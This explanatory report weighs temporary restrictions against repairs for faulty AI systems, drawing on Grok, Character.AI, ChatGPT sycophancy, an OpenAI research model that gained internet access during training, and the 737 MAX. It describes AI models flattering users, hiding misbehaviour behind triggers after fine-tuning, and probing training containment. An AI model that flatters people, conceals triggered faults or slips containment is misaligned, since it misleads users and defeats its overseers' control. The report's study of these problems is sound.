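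The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada recommended that the companies suspend the image tool everywhere until they could show that the safeguards worked. The companies refused, saying that their newer safeguards made this unnecessary. These included better detection of requests to remove clothing and a ban on free image generation in the separate app's image section, which came months after the same limit on X. In June the office concluded that the companies had broken privacy law and that the matter remained unresolved. The companies promised quarterly reports and independent audits, according to the office's *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (2026). The reports and audits may show how often the safeguards fail on each route, but the commissioner has no power to order a suspension if the failure rates are high.

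The two largest investigations have not finished. The European Commission opened its case on January 26 (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026), and an official said then that X's measures had not convinced the Commission. The case was still undecided in early December, when an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect. Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026) points out that X had published three annual reports on its service's risks, as EU law requires, and none mentioned Grok.

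In Britain, Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) had reached no findings on illegal images by mid-October. But Ofcom did discover that, under certain conditions, accounts that had not proved their owner's age could still open pornography behind X's age gate. X fixed this as soon as Ofcom raised it. The age check itself may have worked perfectly, since the fault was in how X handled accounts that had never completed it.

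### Age limits on chatbots

Character.AI, a service on which people talk to AI characters, removed open-ended chat for users under 18 instead of trying to recognise dangerous conversations. It announced the change in October 2025, after lawsuits over the deaths of teenage users, and set a deadline of November 25. It first limited under-18s to two hours of chat a day, then lowered the limit as the deadline approached. They could still use other features, such as making videos and stories with the characters.

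The ban on teenagers using the chat has an advantage over the block on Grok because it requires only one judgment, the user's age. A classifier for dangerous chats has to judge every message, and a harmful attachment to a chatbot may build up over weeks of messages that each look innocent. But a teenager mistaken for an adult keeps full access to the chat, including the kinds of conversations that led to the ban.

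Character.AI said it would estimate users' ages with its own software and outside verification tools. It doesn't appear to have published how many minors the checks identified, how many they missed or how many adults had to prove their age. Without those figures, nobody outside the company can calculate a compliance rate for the age limit, which was one of the strictest in the industry.

There is even less evidence on where the excluded teenagers went. Some may have stopped using companion chatbots, while others may have lied about their age or moved to another service. Alternatives were easy to find. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026), published a year after the ban, describes children turning to chatbots for companionship. The survey covers British children in general and doesn't track anyone who left Character.AI, but it makes it a serious possibility that teenagers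 moved to other chatbots. A useful study would follow the same teenagers before and after such a ban and record their total hours with chatbots and the safeguards on the services they moved to.

OpenAI chose a narrower limit for teenagers. On October 30, 2026, it said that ChatGPT would stop giving them practical information about weapons and security systems, even when the question looks harmless and the account shows no sign of violent intent. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks*, reports that the change was due to begin within weeks. Teenagers can still use the rest of the chatbot, so they have less reason to leave than Character.AI's users had.

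This limit depends on identifying both the user and the subject. If OpenAI's software identified 90% of teenagers and 90% of questions about weapons, and the errors were unrelated, the limit would apply to 81% of the conversations it was meant for. But it doesn't depend on detecting whether a teenager means harm, which is probably the hardest judgment of all. As a result, a 16-year-old who wants to know how a burglar alarm works may get a less useful answer.

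OpenAI estimates age from signals such as behaviour, and Constantin reports that it now keeps checking for new signals instead of deciding once. Repeated checks can catch a teenager whom the first one missed, but they also give the software more chances to mistake an adult for a teenager. Adults can correct that mistake by confirming their age through an outside company, Persona, but they have to give it information about themselves. A teenager whom the software takes for an adult has no comparable reason to report the error.

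Some of the new limits apply to users of all ages. ChatGPT will give less detail about past mass attacks and will not reconstruct one, even if the information is available elsewhere online. It will also be able to end a chat automatically if the user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause an account after several such chats. For the riskiest subjects, applying a rule to all ages removes one of the two ways it can fail, which is misjudging a user's age. Historians and journalists then have to find those details somewhere else, but that may be reasonable when the details are useful mainly to somebody planning an attack.

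### One model at two levels of access

On November 9, 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

Vetting users deals with a problem that classifiers can't solve alone. A hospital's security team and a criminal gang may ask exactly the same question about a software flaw, and the two requests differ only in who is asking and why. A company that can't check this has to refuse both or help both. Vetting lets it keep a broad block for the public while still giving security professionals access to the model.

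Vetting is likely to make two kinds of error. It may leave a careful independent researcher who belongs to no recognised organisation with only Fable, and it may give Mythos to an employee of an approved laboratory who misuses it. Anthropic's experience with about 24,000 fraudulent accounts suggests that it needs more than an email address to tell applicants apart. An organisation with a public record is harder to fake than an account, but approving the organisation doesn't establish who will use the model.

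Mythos and Fable use the same model, so the model behind Fable can do everything Mythos can. The safety of the public version therefore depends on its safeguards staying on and working wherever customers can reach it. Anthropic can at least change the limit quickly, by approving an organisation or cutting one off, without training another model.

An outsider would need to know how often Fable declines harmless requests, how often it helps with harmful ones, and how many Mythos applicants Anthropic turns away to judge whether the two levels work. A low rate of misuse among Mythos customers would not be enough, because it could result from good vetting or from vetting so strict that many of the defenders who need the model never get it.

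### Cutting a model off from the internet

All of these limits concern what a customer may get from a model, but in September 2026 OpenAI had to restrict a research model that had no customers. The model gained limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks in August.

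OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. A usage policy would have been pointless, since there was no user to read it and nobody to penalise. The lack of a connection limits the system itself and blocks harmless and dangerous web requests alike, so nobody has to work out what the model is trying to do.

A rule that blocks all connections is simpler to enforce than one that has to distinguish good connections from bad ones, but people still have to implement it correctly. Large training systems need to move data between many computers, and someone can make a mistake at any link. OpenAI has its strongest models continually test the containment, and a capable model may find gaps that human engineers overlook. Failed attempts don't prove that no gap exists, particularly if a later model is better at finding gaps.

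OpenAI also built a central system that can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. If staff take an hour to notice that a model has reached the internet, the total delay is an hour and 35 seconds, so detecting the problem quickly matters far more than shortening the 35 seconds.

The network restriction mostly burdens OpenAI. Its researchers can no longer let a model practise on the live web during frontier training, and may have to build copies of websites or use stored pages instead. That may slow some research or make models worse at tasks on the real web. But the company that bears this burden also controls the system, and the people the restriction protects don't have to do anything. Few of the restrictions on chatbot users have these advantages.

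The removal of live access applies only during training. Customers may later use the model as an agent that needs the web to do its job, and OpenAI then has to rely on narrower limits, such as a list of permitted sites or a requirement that a person approve certain actions. Good containment during training is no evidence that those limits will hold.

### The same question through another interface

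A safeguard can also fail to apply when a question arrives by a different route. Before the US elections of November 2026, testers working for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good asked seven chatbots practical questions about voting. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) reports that 14% of the answers in October were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Anthropic's Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

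Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, which other companies use to build Claude into their own products. The nonprofit answered that it had found comparable results on the web interface, where ordinary users talk to Claude.

Anthropic's explanation is plausible in principle. Companies often add instructions, search tools or filters to their own apps, so a test of the bare model can understate how well the app performs. But a voter might use Claude through another company's website, and that company may not know which protections it has to add. If the explanation is right, anyone using a product built without those safeguards could still have gotten the wrong answers.

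If the nonprofit is right, the problem is more serious, because the safeguards made little difference even where they were supposed to be active. But "comparable" could include a modest improvement, and voting rules change close to an election, so it may not be fair to compare answers collected on different days. To settle the dispute, researchers could send the same questions through both interfaces on the same day, several times each, and record which safeguards were active. An error rate of one in three on the developer interface and one in twenty on the website would support Anthropic, while similar rates on both would support the testers.

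Companies could routinely publish results in this form, with a separate failure rate for the website, the phone app, the developer interface and any product that embeds the model. xAI couldn't give Canada's privacy commissioner even a breakdown of the harmful images made through its separate app, because it had no reliable way to count them.

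## Is repairing the model more reliable?

A restriction works only if someone or something recognises the situation in which the model misbehaves. A successful repair has the advantage of not needing this, but a repair can miss part of the fault, wear off during later training or damage something that used to work.

### What each repair changes

A rollback replaces the whole model with an earlier version. This is quick, and the developer already knows roughly how the old version behaves. But it loses the update's improvements and brings back any faults the old version had.

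Further training adjusts the model's weights. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Unlearning makes chosen outputs less likely. Engineers can also edit the weights directly to strengthen or weaken a behaviour. All of these methods can also change the model's answers to questions the engineers weren't considering.

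A new system prompt (the hidden instructions that a product adds to each conversation) does not change the model's weights. It can repair that product, but another company's app that uses the same model without those instructions still has the fault.

New checks in the surrounding software can be repairs or restrictions, depending on what happens after they find a problem. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) describes both kinds in a collection of personal files that AI coding agents edited every day. One check looked for outdated numbers before accepting a change. When it found one, it showed the agent the correct number, and the agent fixed the file and finished the job. Another simply blocked dangerous commands, such as mass deletions.

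The first check repaired the system as a whole, because the same task now ended well, while the second restricted it. Similarly, if software compares the chatbot's tapering schedule with official instructions and makes the model correct it, the system is repaired because the patient gets a safe schedule. Software that withholds every answer containing a dose restricts the system, even if it runs at the same point in the program.

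### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used, because it flattered users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the scores used in reinforcement learning. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so these ratings can reward flattery. OpenAI initially assessed that the changes together had weakened the main score, which had been limiting flattery.

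Testing missed the problem partly because none of the launch tests measured flattery. The automated test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response. The user trial was a poor test for flattery because users' liking for agreement, which had distorted the training, could also make the trial look successful.

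OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it had seen the problem, and that night it changed the system prompt as a stopgap. On Monday it began the rollback, which took about 24 hours.

The rollback restored the previous version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI called more balanced. But OpenAI had no launch test for flattery when it released that version either, and its two accounts of the episode give no measurements of either version. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised further changes to training and system prompts, so it evidently didn't consider the rollback a complete repair. Fortune (2025) reported that experts saw no easy fix and considered flattery an industry-wide problem. When a CNN (2025) reporter asked the restored chatbot whether she was a god, it replied that there was no evidence she was one in any literal sense. That answer was better, but one question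 can't show how often the chatbot still flattered people.

### Flattery after the rollback

Later tests suggest that newer models still flatter users, but less. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) reports on 56 long conversations with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, in which another model played a user with conspiracy theories, signs of mania or pseudoscientific ideas. On the ordinary chat website, ChatGPT-4o showed about three times as much bad behaviour per reply as ChatGPT-5, counting flattery, escalation, harmful advice and support for delusions. ChatGPT-5 still flattered users and rarely challenged them. These tests took place months after the rollback, so restoring an older GPT-4o had not solved the wider problem.

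Progress has not been steady at other companies. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) measured flattery in three generations of Google's Gemini models. The average score rose from 1.43 in Gemini 2.0 to 1.83 in Gemini 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in Gemini 3.0, about where it started.

In *FIGS* (September 2026), Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues tested eight recent models in conversations where a simulated user kept pressing for agreement. Failure rates ranged from 26% of conversations (Grok 4.6) to 64% (Gemini 3.8 Flash), with GPT-6 Astra at 27%. The team wrote the scenarios to provoke flattery, so these rates are probably much higher than in everyday use.

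The same study shows that a quick repair can make another problem worse. A system prompt that put accuracy first cut Gemini 3.8 Flash's flattery failures from 64% to 7%. But in a separate set of conversations that tested whether the model acknowledged people's feelings and circumstances, its failures rose from 5.5% to 42%. A company that measured only flattery would have missed that increase. A more balanced prompt reduced flattery failures to 25% without making the replies colder. Pulipaka and colleagues had tuned that prompt by hand against their own scoring rules, so it may do less well elsewhere.

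Less flattery doesn't necessarily mean less harm, either. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people a series of economic and social choices. Their chatbot favoured arguments for whatever a person was already inclined to do, yet talking to it moved people's choices away from their first inclination on average. The information in its answers apparently outweighed the flattery. The flattery still mattered, because a version told to flatter more moved people less far from their first inclination. The tasks were short, and the result may not carry over to somebody who spends hours a day with a chatbot and regards it as a friend.

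### Can a fault be confined to one use?

A restriction on one subject works best when the cause of the fault is specific to that subject. Suppose the chatbot gives bad tapering schedules because its training data contained too few correct ones. Blocking dosing questions would keep it from giving those schedules, and training it on correct ones might fix the fault.

But the model could also give the same bad schedule to please a patient who wants to stop quickly. The complaint over Bowen Wan's death describes something like this, alleging that ChatGPT assured her she could cut down her pills without telling her doctor. A dosing filter would not remove that tendency, so the model could still endorse a reckless investment to please another user.

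A general tendency can look confined to a few subjects because it is stronger in them. In a passage quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, Anthropic reported flattery in 38% of Claude conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, and described these subjects as exceptions. Pulipaka and colleagues found the most failures in conversations about family and friends and the fewest in science and technology. A company could exclude the worst subject and still leave a good deal of flattery in the others.

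A fault may also show up far from its cause. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained models to write code with security flaws without telling the user. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. An engineer who noticed the medical advice first might add medical training or block health questions, but neither would deal with the cause.

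The effects of narrow training don't always spread this way. Models trained on secure code didn't show the effect, and *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found it weak in a small model, Qwen3-4B. So a fault found in one subject may be confined to it, but the developer has to test other subjects to find out.

### Repairs that hide a fault

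Even a broad set of tests can miss what remains after a repair. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) took GPT-4o models that had been trained on insecure code and trained them further on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. Bad answers almost disappeared on the usual test questions, but were about ten times more common when the researchers asked for answers as Python code, which resembled the insecure-code training.

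That higher rate was still only 0.41%, so the repair had removed most of the misbehaviour. The gap was much larger when the researchers mixed good and bad examples from the start, as might happen if a developer failed to clean its data. When 20% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave bad answers less than 0.4% of the time on the usual questions but 22% of the time with the coding format. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were recipes for poisonous fish dishes and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The model gave bad answers to 8.7% of messages about being bored on a fishing trip and to none about being bored on a road trip.

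In these cases the good examples made the model misbehave under fewer conditions. This still protects most users, since few will encounter the trigger. But the developer may believe the fault is gone, and it can't write a sensible restriction for a trigger it doesn't know about.

Unlearning may help if the developer has identified the unwanted side effect in advance. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) reports experiments in which training a model to show one behaviour also brought out another. When the researchers made the model unlearn the second behaviour before this training, it still learned the first and did not show the second at all.

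### Do repairs survive later training?

Developers and their customers often keep training a repaired model. A study by He and colleagues tested how this affects several kinds of repair. They deliberately created two faulty versions of the open model GPT-OSS-20B. One cheated on multiple-choice questions by following a planted hint to a wrong answer. The other, trained on insecure code, gave harmful answers on many subjects.

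The team compared ordinary fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with its own method, PEARL. PEARL saves bad answers from the faulty model, cuts them off partway and rewards the model for recovering from that point. The table shows how often the fault appeared.

| Fault | Repair | Just after the repair | After harmless training | After retraining on the bad examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating (70.3% before repair) | Fine-tuning | 5.9% | 11.1% | 35.5% |
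| | Reinforcement learning | 6.6% | 12.4% | 36.3% |
| | PEARL | 2.0% | 4.1% | 21.8% |
| Harmful answers (29.5% before repair) | Fine-tuning | 3.8% | Little change | 14.8% |
| | Reinforcement learning | 3.2% | Little change | 6.3% |
| | PEARL | 1.0% | Little change | Under 2% |

The last column shows a severe test, which trained the repaired models on 2,000 examples of cheating or 18,000 of insecure code. A developer is unlikely to repeat the original mistake on that scale, though anyone who downloads an open model could. The column for harmless training is closer to ordinary practice. Cheating roughly doubled after that training, whichever repair method was used, but stayed well below the faulty model's level. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, ordinary fine-tuning held up better than PEARL against 2,000 new examples of cheating.

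Some of this relapse may have little to do with the repair. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) gave repaired models a short round of harmless training and found that hints swayed them more afterwards. In the Gemma models, the repairs lost between 19% and 45% of their benefit. The same training also made the unrepaired model easier to sway. After the researchers subtracted that increase, the relapse in the Gemma models was too small to distinguish from chance.

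Engineers also can't confirm that a repair still works by looking for it inside the model. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026), researchers edited a model's weights to change its behaviour and then trained it further. The edit was still there even when the old behaviour had come back. They recommend testing the behaviour again after any later training.

### What repairs can break

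A repair can make a fault disappear by damaging the model. When He and colleagues used a form of unlearning on the cheating version of Qwen3-4B, the cheating rate fell from 71.9% to 0.6%, the lowest of any method they tried. On questions with hints, the model no longer chose the planted answer, but it answered only 0.7% correctly, compared with 42.9% for the original model. Without hints it still got 39.5% right, down from 53.8% for the original model.

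Other repairs work well on one model and badly on another. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied small models that run on a user's device as a last check before actions such as deleting a file. Each model received a queue of ten requests and should have refused the seventh. In one version of the queue, the third request was ordinary. In the other, it resembled the seventh, but somebody had lifted the restriction on it, so approving it was correct.

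Correctly approving the lookalike made all 13 models more likely to wrongly approve the forbidden item later. Nemotron-3.5, the worst affected, wrongly approved the forbidden item in 84 of 1,536 queues with the ordinary item and 813 of 1,536 with the lookalike. The models seemed to copy their earlier decision instead of checking the new item's status.

Tian and colleagues compared a trained repair with five that leave the weights unchanged. They also checked whether the agent still completed ordinary tasks and whether it asked the user more questions about them.

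| Repair | How it works | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Training on another model's decisions | A less affected model shows how to handle both the permitted and the forbidden item | Removed the fault in all 11 models treated, but didn't carry over to new kinds of task in two |
| Status lookup | The agent looks up whether each item is permitted | Removed most of the effect overall, but two of six models completed fewer ordinary tasks |
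| Second opinion | The same model judges each approval again without the history | Worked in six of seven models, but led to more questions for the user |
| Sensitivity check | The software blocks an approval that changes when earlier items are deleted | Worked in all four models tested, but one failed the check on ordinary tasks |
| Rewritten history | The record attributes the earlier approval to somebody else | Worked in six of seven models, but didn't carry over to a new kind of task |
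| Extra instruction | The prompt tells the agent to check each item's status | Worked in one of two tests, and led to more questions for the user |

The training repair did best and adds no delay when the agent is in use, but its success depended on including the permitted lookalike in the training examples. Before any repair, the model granite-4.2-8B avoided the mistake in 82% of queues containing the lookalike. The full repair raised this to 100%. A repair that left the lookalike out of the training examples lowered it to 42%, making the agent much less safe than it was with no repair.

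### How to verify a repair

The developer should first reproduce the fault without the repair, since otherwise a clean result may have another explanation. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi did this with five failures from a log of 118. For each, he made a copy of the files from just before the fix and another with only that fix added. An agent running Claude Sonnet 5.5 then tried the original task three times in each copy.

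| Past failure | Fix | Failures without the fix | Failures with the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving outdated counts in documents | Automatic check | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Quoting a decision that had been reversed | Written rule | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Using a forbidden dash in a letter | Automatic check | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Wiping unsaved work | Command blocker | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Overestimating how long a task would take | Written rule | Agent declined the task | Agent declined the task |

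In three of the four completed tasks, the agent avoided the mistake without the fix. The newer model may have been better, or the replay may have missed whatever triggered the original failure. Someone who had tested only the copies with the fixes might have credited the fixes with every success. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, did attempt the time estimates and got two of three badly wrong both with and without the written rule.

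Three runs are too few to show that a fault is gone. A fault that occurs in 30% of runs would not appear in any of the three about a third of the time. At the 0.41% rate that Dubiński and colleagues measured, a test of 100 answers would find no failures about two thirds of the time, and a 95% chance of seeing at least one would take about 730 answers. More runs are often affordable, though. The 30 replays with Sonnet 5.5 took ten minutes and cost about $3.55.

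The next step is to vary the situation. For the dosing chatbot, testers could ask about other drugs, use other languages, request the schedule as a table or as code, and push back when the model urges caution. They should also test long conversations. Pulipaka and colleagues found that 94% of the flattery failures came after the model's first reply, so single-question tests would have missed them. Testers should keep some of these variants from the engineers making the repair, who might otherwise train the model to pass those particular tests.

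Tests for side effects have to cover ordinary uses as well as the faulty one. In the coding project, the command blocker rejected a harmless edit because the text quoted a forbidden command. Another fix, a program that kept copies of the files up to date, sometimes caused conflicts while an agent was working. For a chatbot, the developer should at least compare accuracy, refusals and tone before and after the repair.

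Monitoring after release matters because a model can change while keeping the same name. Kirgis and colleagues tested the same OpenAI developer interface twice, two months apart, and found that its behaviour had reversed. They also found nearly twice as much bad behaviour from ChatGPT-4o through the developer interface as on the chat website. A developer therefore needs to repeat its saved tests after every update and on every interface. User ratings are a poor substitute for these tests when the fault is flattery, because the people being flattered may give the response a thumbs-up.

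## How long may a restriction stand in for a repair?

People keep using the system while engineers build and test a repair. A restriction can protect users until the repair is ready, but it can also remove the pressure to finish the work. Aviation regulators use separate terms for temporary measures and those that resolve the problem.

### Interim and terminating actions

When the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, finds an unsafe condition in a type of aircraft, it issues an *airworthiness directive*, an order that operators must follow. The directive may require an *interim action*, such as a repeated inspection, an operating limit or a new procedure for pilots, to reduce the risk while engineers work on a permanent fix. A *terminating action* removes the unsafe condition, so the inspections or limits can stop. AviationPros' *Regulatory Discord* gives replacing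 a defective part as a typical example.

The terminating action isn't always mandatory. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives Manual* lets the agency include one in a rule as an option, because an option puts no extra burden on airlines. Making it mandatory can take another round of rulemaking. So an airline might keep inspecting a part for years if that costs less than replacing it, which is reasonable if the inspections reliably catch the fault.

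The FAA also holds, in *Airworthiness Directives Legal Interpretation* (2016), that operators must keep a required modification in place. According to AviationPros, many in the industry argue instead that ordinary maintenance rules apply once the work is done. The FAA's view seems the better guide for AI models, because later training can undo a repair.

### The 737 MAX between two crashes

On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Suspicion soon fell on MCAS, software that moves a surface on the tail to push the nose down when a sensor shows the aircraft pitched too steeply into the oncoming air. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. If that sensor gave a false reading, MCAS pushed the nose down, then did so again five seconds after the pilot corrected it. It activated more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight.

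On November 7 the FAA ordered crews to use a revised emergency procedure, which included switching off the motor that moves the tail surface. In a later review, the FAA (2020) described this order as an interim action. The agency had already decided that the permanent fix would be a design change, and it told Boeing to work on the software.

The plan had both parts from the start, but the interim part was an instruction that worked only if a crew recognised the fault and reacted in time. The most detailed account is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The FAA's order listed nine possible signs of the fault but didn't mention MCAS, which most pilots had never heard of. The FAA had deleted the name from a draft because it thought an unfamiliar term might confuse crews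 in an emergency. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told the committee that the signs differed from those of the emergency the procedure was written for, and that the order required no training.

In December the FAA projected that relying on this procedure without a software fix would result in 15.4 fatal crashes and 2,921 deaths over the life of the fleet, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure says the estimate covered about 30 years and 4,800 aircraft and assumed the emergency order stayed in force throughout. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while it waited for the fix.

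The decision depended on an assumption about pilots. AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) reports that the FAA assumed 99 of 100 crews would follow the order and react successfully within 10 seconds. The projection works out to one crash per 9,400 aircraft-years or so. The FAA expected the fix by July 2019. If an average of 350 aircraft flew for the eight months until then, they would accumulate about 233 aircraft-years. The table shows roughly how much the assumption about pilots mattered, assuming that crashes rise in proportion to the share of crews that fail.

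| Crews that fail to react in time | Crashes over the life of the fleet | Expected crashes in the eight months before the fix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (the FAA's assumption) | 15.4 | 0.025 |
| 1 in 10 | 154 | 0.25 |
| 1 in 2 | 770 | 1.2 |

Under the FAA's assumption, the chance of a second crash before July was about 2.5%. That is high for an airliner, but an official might accept it for a few months to avoid grounding a fleet. If instead half of all crews would fail, a second crash was more likely than not.

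There were reasons to doubt the 99%. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to the fault in a simulator and judged the result "catastrophic". In its guidance, the FAA expected pilots to react in four seconds. Boeing found no record of telling the FAA about the test. One pilot's simulator session can't establish a failure rate, but the FAA doesn't seem to have had a better measurement. The Columbian reports that an independent review later criticised the agency's risk method for using subjective judgments in place of data.

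The FAA's safety chief, Ali Bahrami, defended the decision by saying that pilots are part of the system and that the design relies on them to do certain things. This is true of every airliner, but it doesn't settle whether pilots could do this particular thing within seconds, while several unrelated alarms were going off.

The deadline was also unreliable. On November 27 a Boeing official told the American Airlines pilots' union that the software might be ready in "six weeks-ish". By March, Boeing's target was April 12, according to Insurance Journal (2020). Meanwhile Boeing had delivered nearly 150 more aircraft, each of which added to the number of people who depended on the procedure. These deliveries increased the fleet by more than 60%, to 387.

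On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing all 157 people on board. A second crash was possible even if the FAA's assumption was right, but the chance was about 2.5%, compared with about 71% if half of crews would fail. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days after the crash and cleared it to return to service on November 18, 2020, after a 20-month review.

The repaired software compares two sensors, activates only once each time the angle climbs steeply, and stops before the pilots lose the ability to raise the nose. The FAA required that, after any foreseeable failure of this part of the tail, safe flight not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure. Boeing also revised or added eight procedures and proposed more training, so pilots still have instructions to follow, but safety depends less on them.

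HSToday reports that the Transportation Department's inspector general, in a later review, recommended that the FAA document how it makes decisions such as grounding a fleet. The FAA agreed. If officials had written down in November 2018 what would trigger a grounding, the outcome might have been different, because they would have had to decide how many late reactions or missed software deadlines to tolerate.

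### Google Photos, Bing and Gemini

AI companies have also used restrictions to gain time for repairs, with different results. In 2015 the software developer Jacky Alciné found that Google Photos had labelled pictures of Black people as gorillas. Google removed the "gorilla" tag and admitted that its recognition feature still needed a lot of improvement, according to PhoneArena's *Google Photos tags dark-skinned people as gorillas, executive apologizes*.

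The New York Times' *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* (2023) showed that the block was still there eight years later. The article, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, describes a test with 44 images of people, animals and objects. Google Photos found cats and kangaroos but no gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys. Apple's app also missed most primates.

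It is unclear whether the block is still in place in late 2026. Museum of Failure's *Google Photos* says it remained "nearly a decade later", but the page is undated and reports no test. Ars Technica's *After complaints, Google will make it easier to disable gen AI search* (2026) explains that users can now choose between the classic search and a version that runs on Google's Gemini models. The Gemini version may not depend on the old labels at all. Nobody appears to have published a new test of either version.

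The block stopped the insult, at least in the labels, without any cooperation from users. But it didn't show whether Google had repaired the underlying recognition. Google may well have a much better model by now and still see no reason to risk lifting the block. Suppose a new model mislabelled only one in a million photos of Black people, and users uploaded 100 million such photos a day (both numbers are invented). Lifting the block would then cause 100 insults a day, and the benefit would be helping people find their zoo pictures.

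Microsoft relaxed its limit much faster. In February 2023 its new Bing chatbot sometimes became hostile or declared its love for users during long conversations. Microsoft said that very long sessions could confuse the model, and it capped use at five exchanges per conversation and 50 per day. Four days later it raised the caps to six and 60, and by June they had reached 30 and 300. The initial five-exchange cap hardly affected most users, who by Microsoft's account found their answers within that limit.

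Microsoft kept adjusting the chatbot during those months, so it may have repaired part of the fault. But it doesn't seem to have published how often long conversations went wrong before and after. Raising the cap in steps was sensible because each step could reveal problems before the next. But outsiders couldn't tell whether Microsoft raised the cap because it had fixed the model or because it was tired of complaints.

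The repair is easier to identify with Gemini. In February 2024 Google stopped the chatbot from generating images of people after it produced racially diverse pictures of Nazi-era German soldiers. Google said it had tuned the tool to show a range of people without allowing for requests where a range was clearly wrong. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, expected the feature back within a couple of weeks, but it took six months. Google then replaced the faulty image model with Imagen 3 and restored the feature, at first only for paying subscribers. Google kept a narrower restriction that barred photorealistic pictures of identifiable people and any pictures of children.

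A company can also lift a restriction without repairing the model. O'Brien and colleagues describe an imaginary company whose model is used to run a destabilisation campaign. The company limits how many prompts its customers can send each hour, exempting approved customers such as emergency services. Several months later, after identifying the attackers and adding tracking and other restrictions, it lifts the limit. The model is still as capable of running such a campaign as before. That may be good enough if the tracking works, but the company would be wrong to call the problem fixed.

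### What a temporary limit needs

Microsoft now publishes advice on this for organisations that run AI systems. *Incident response readiness for AI systems* divides the response into three stages:

- In the first hour, the organisation blocks inputs known to cause harm, turns on filters or restricts access.
- In the first 24 hours, it extends these measures to related variants of the problem.
- Over the following days or weeks, it fixes the source by changing the classifier, the model or the wider system.

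Microsoft calls lists of allowed and blocked inputs "triage tools, not durable solutions". The company advises organisations to write down who owns each stage, what must be true before it begins and ends, and when to escalate. It also recommends a watch period after each stage, because an AI system that passes a test once may fail it the next time.

This set of conditions is nearly complete, but it doesn't cover what happens if the third stage takes too long. The table adds a condition for that and applies all six to the dosing chatbot's filter. The figures in the table are only examples.

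| Condition | What the maker could write down | The problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A stated fault | The model gives tapering schedules that lower the dose too fast | Nobody can say whether a later update fixed it |
| An owner | One named manager, with authority over the model team | The filter's staff and the model's staff each wait for the other |
| A deadline | 90 days | The filter becomes permanent without anyone choosing that |
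| Monitoring | Weekly counts of dosing answers that get through and harmless questions that the filter blocks | The maker learns of failures from lawsuits |
| A test for lifting it | No unsafe schedule in 1,500 new test conversations, and no loss of accuracy elsewhere | Commercial pressure decides |
| A default if the test fails | The filter stays, and the maker offers no new health products until a retrained model passes | Missing the deadline costs the maker nothing |

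The default matters most when the maker controls the timetable. While the 737 MAX kept flying, passengers bore most of the risk of a late repair. After the grounding, delay also cost Boeing and the airlines a great deal of money. A default that withdraws the product when a repair is late also makes delay expensive for the maker, which gives it a reason to finish on time.

Withdrawal isn't always the right default, however. If the restriction itself does serious harm, it may be better to let it expire unless somebody justifies keeping it. The compulsory blood tests for clozapine lasted 35 years, and an expiry date might have forced regulators to ask much sooner whether long-term patients still needed them. A maker therefore has to judge whether lifting the restriction too early would be worse than keeping it too long.

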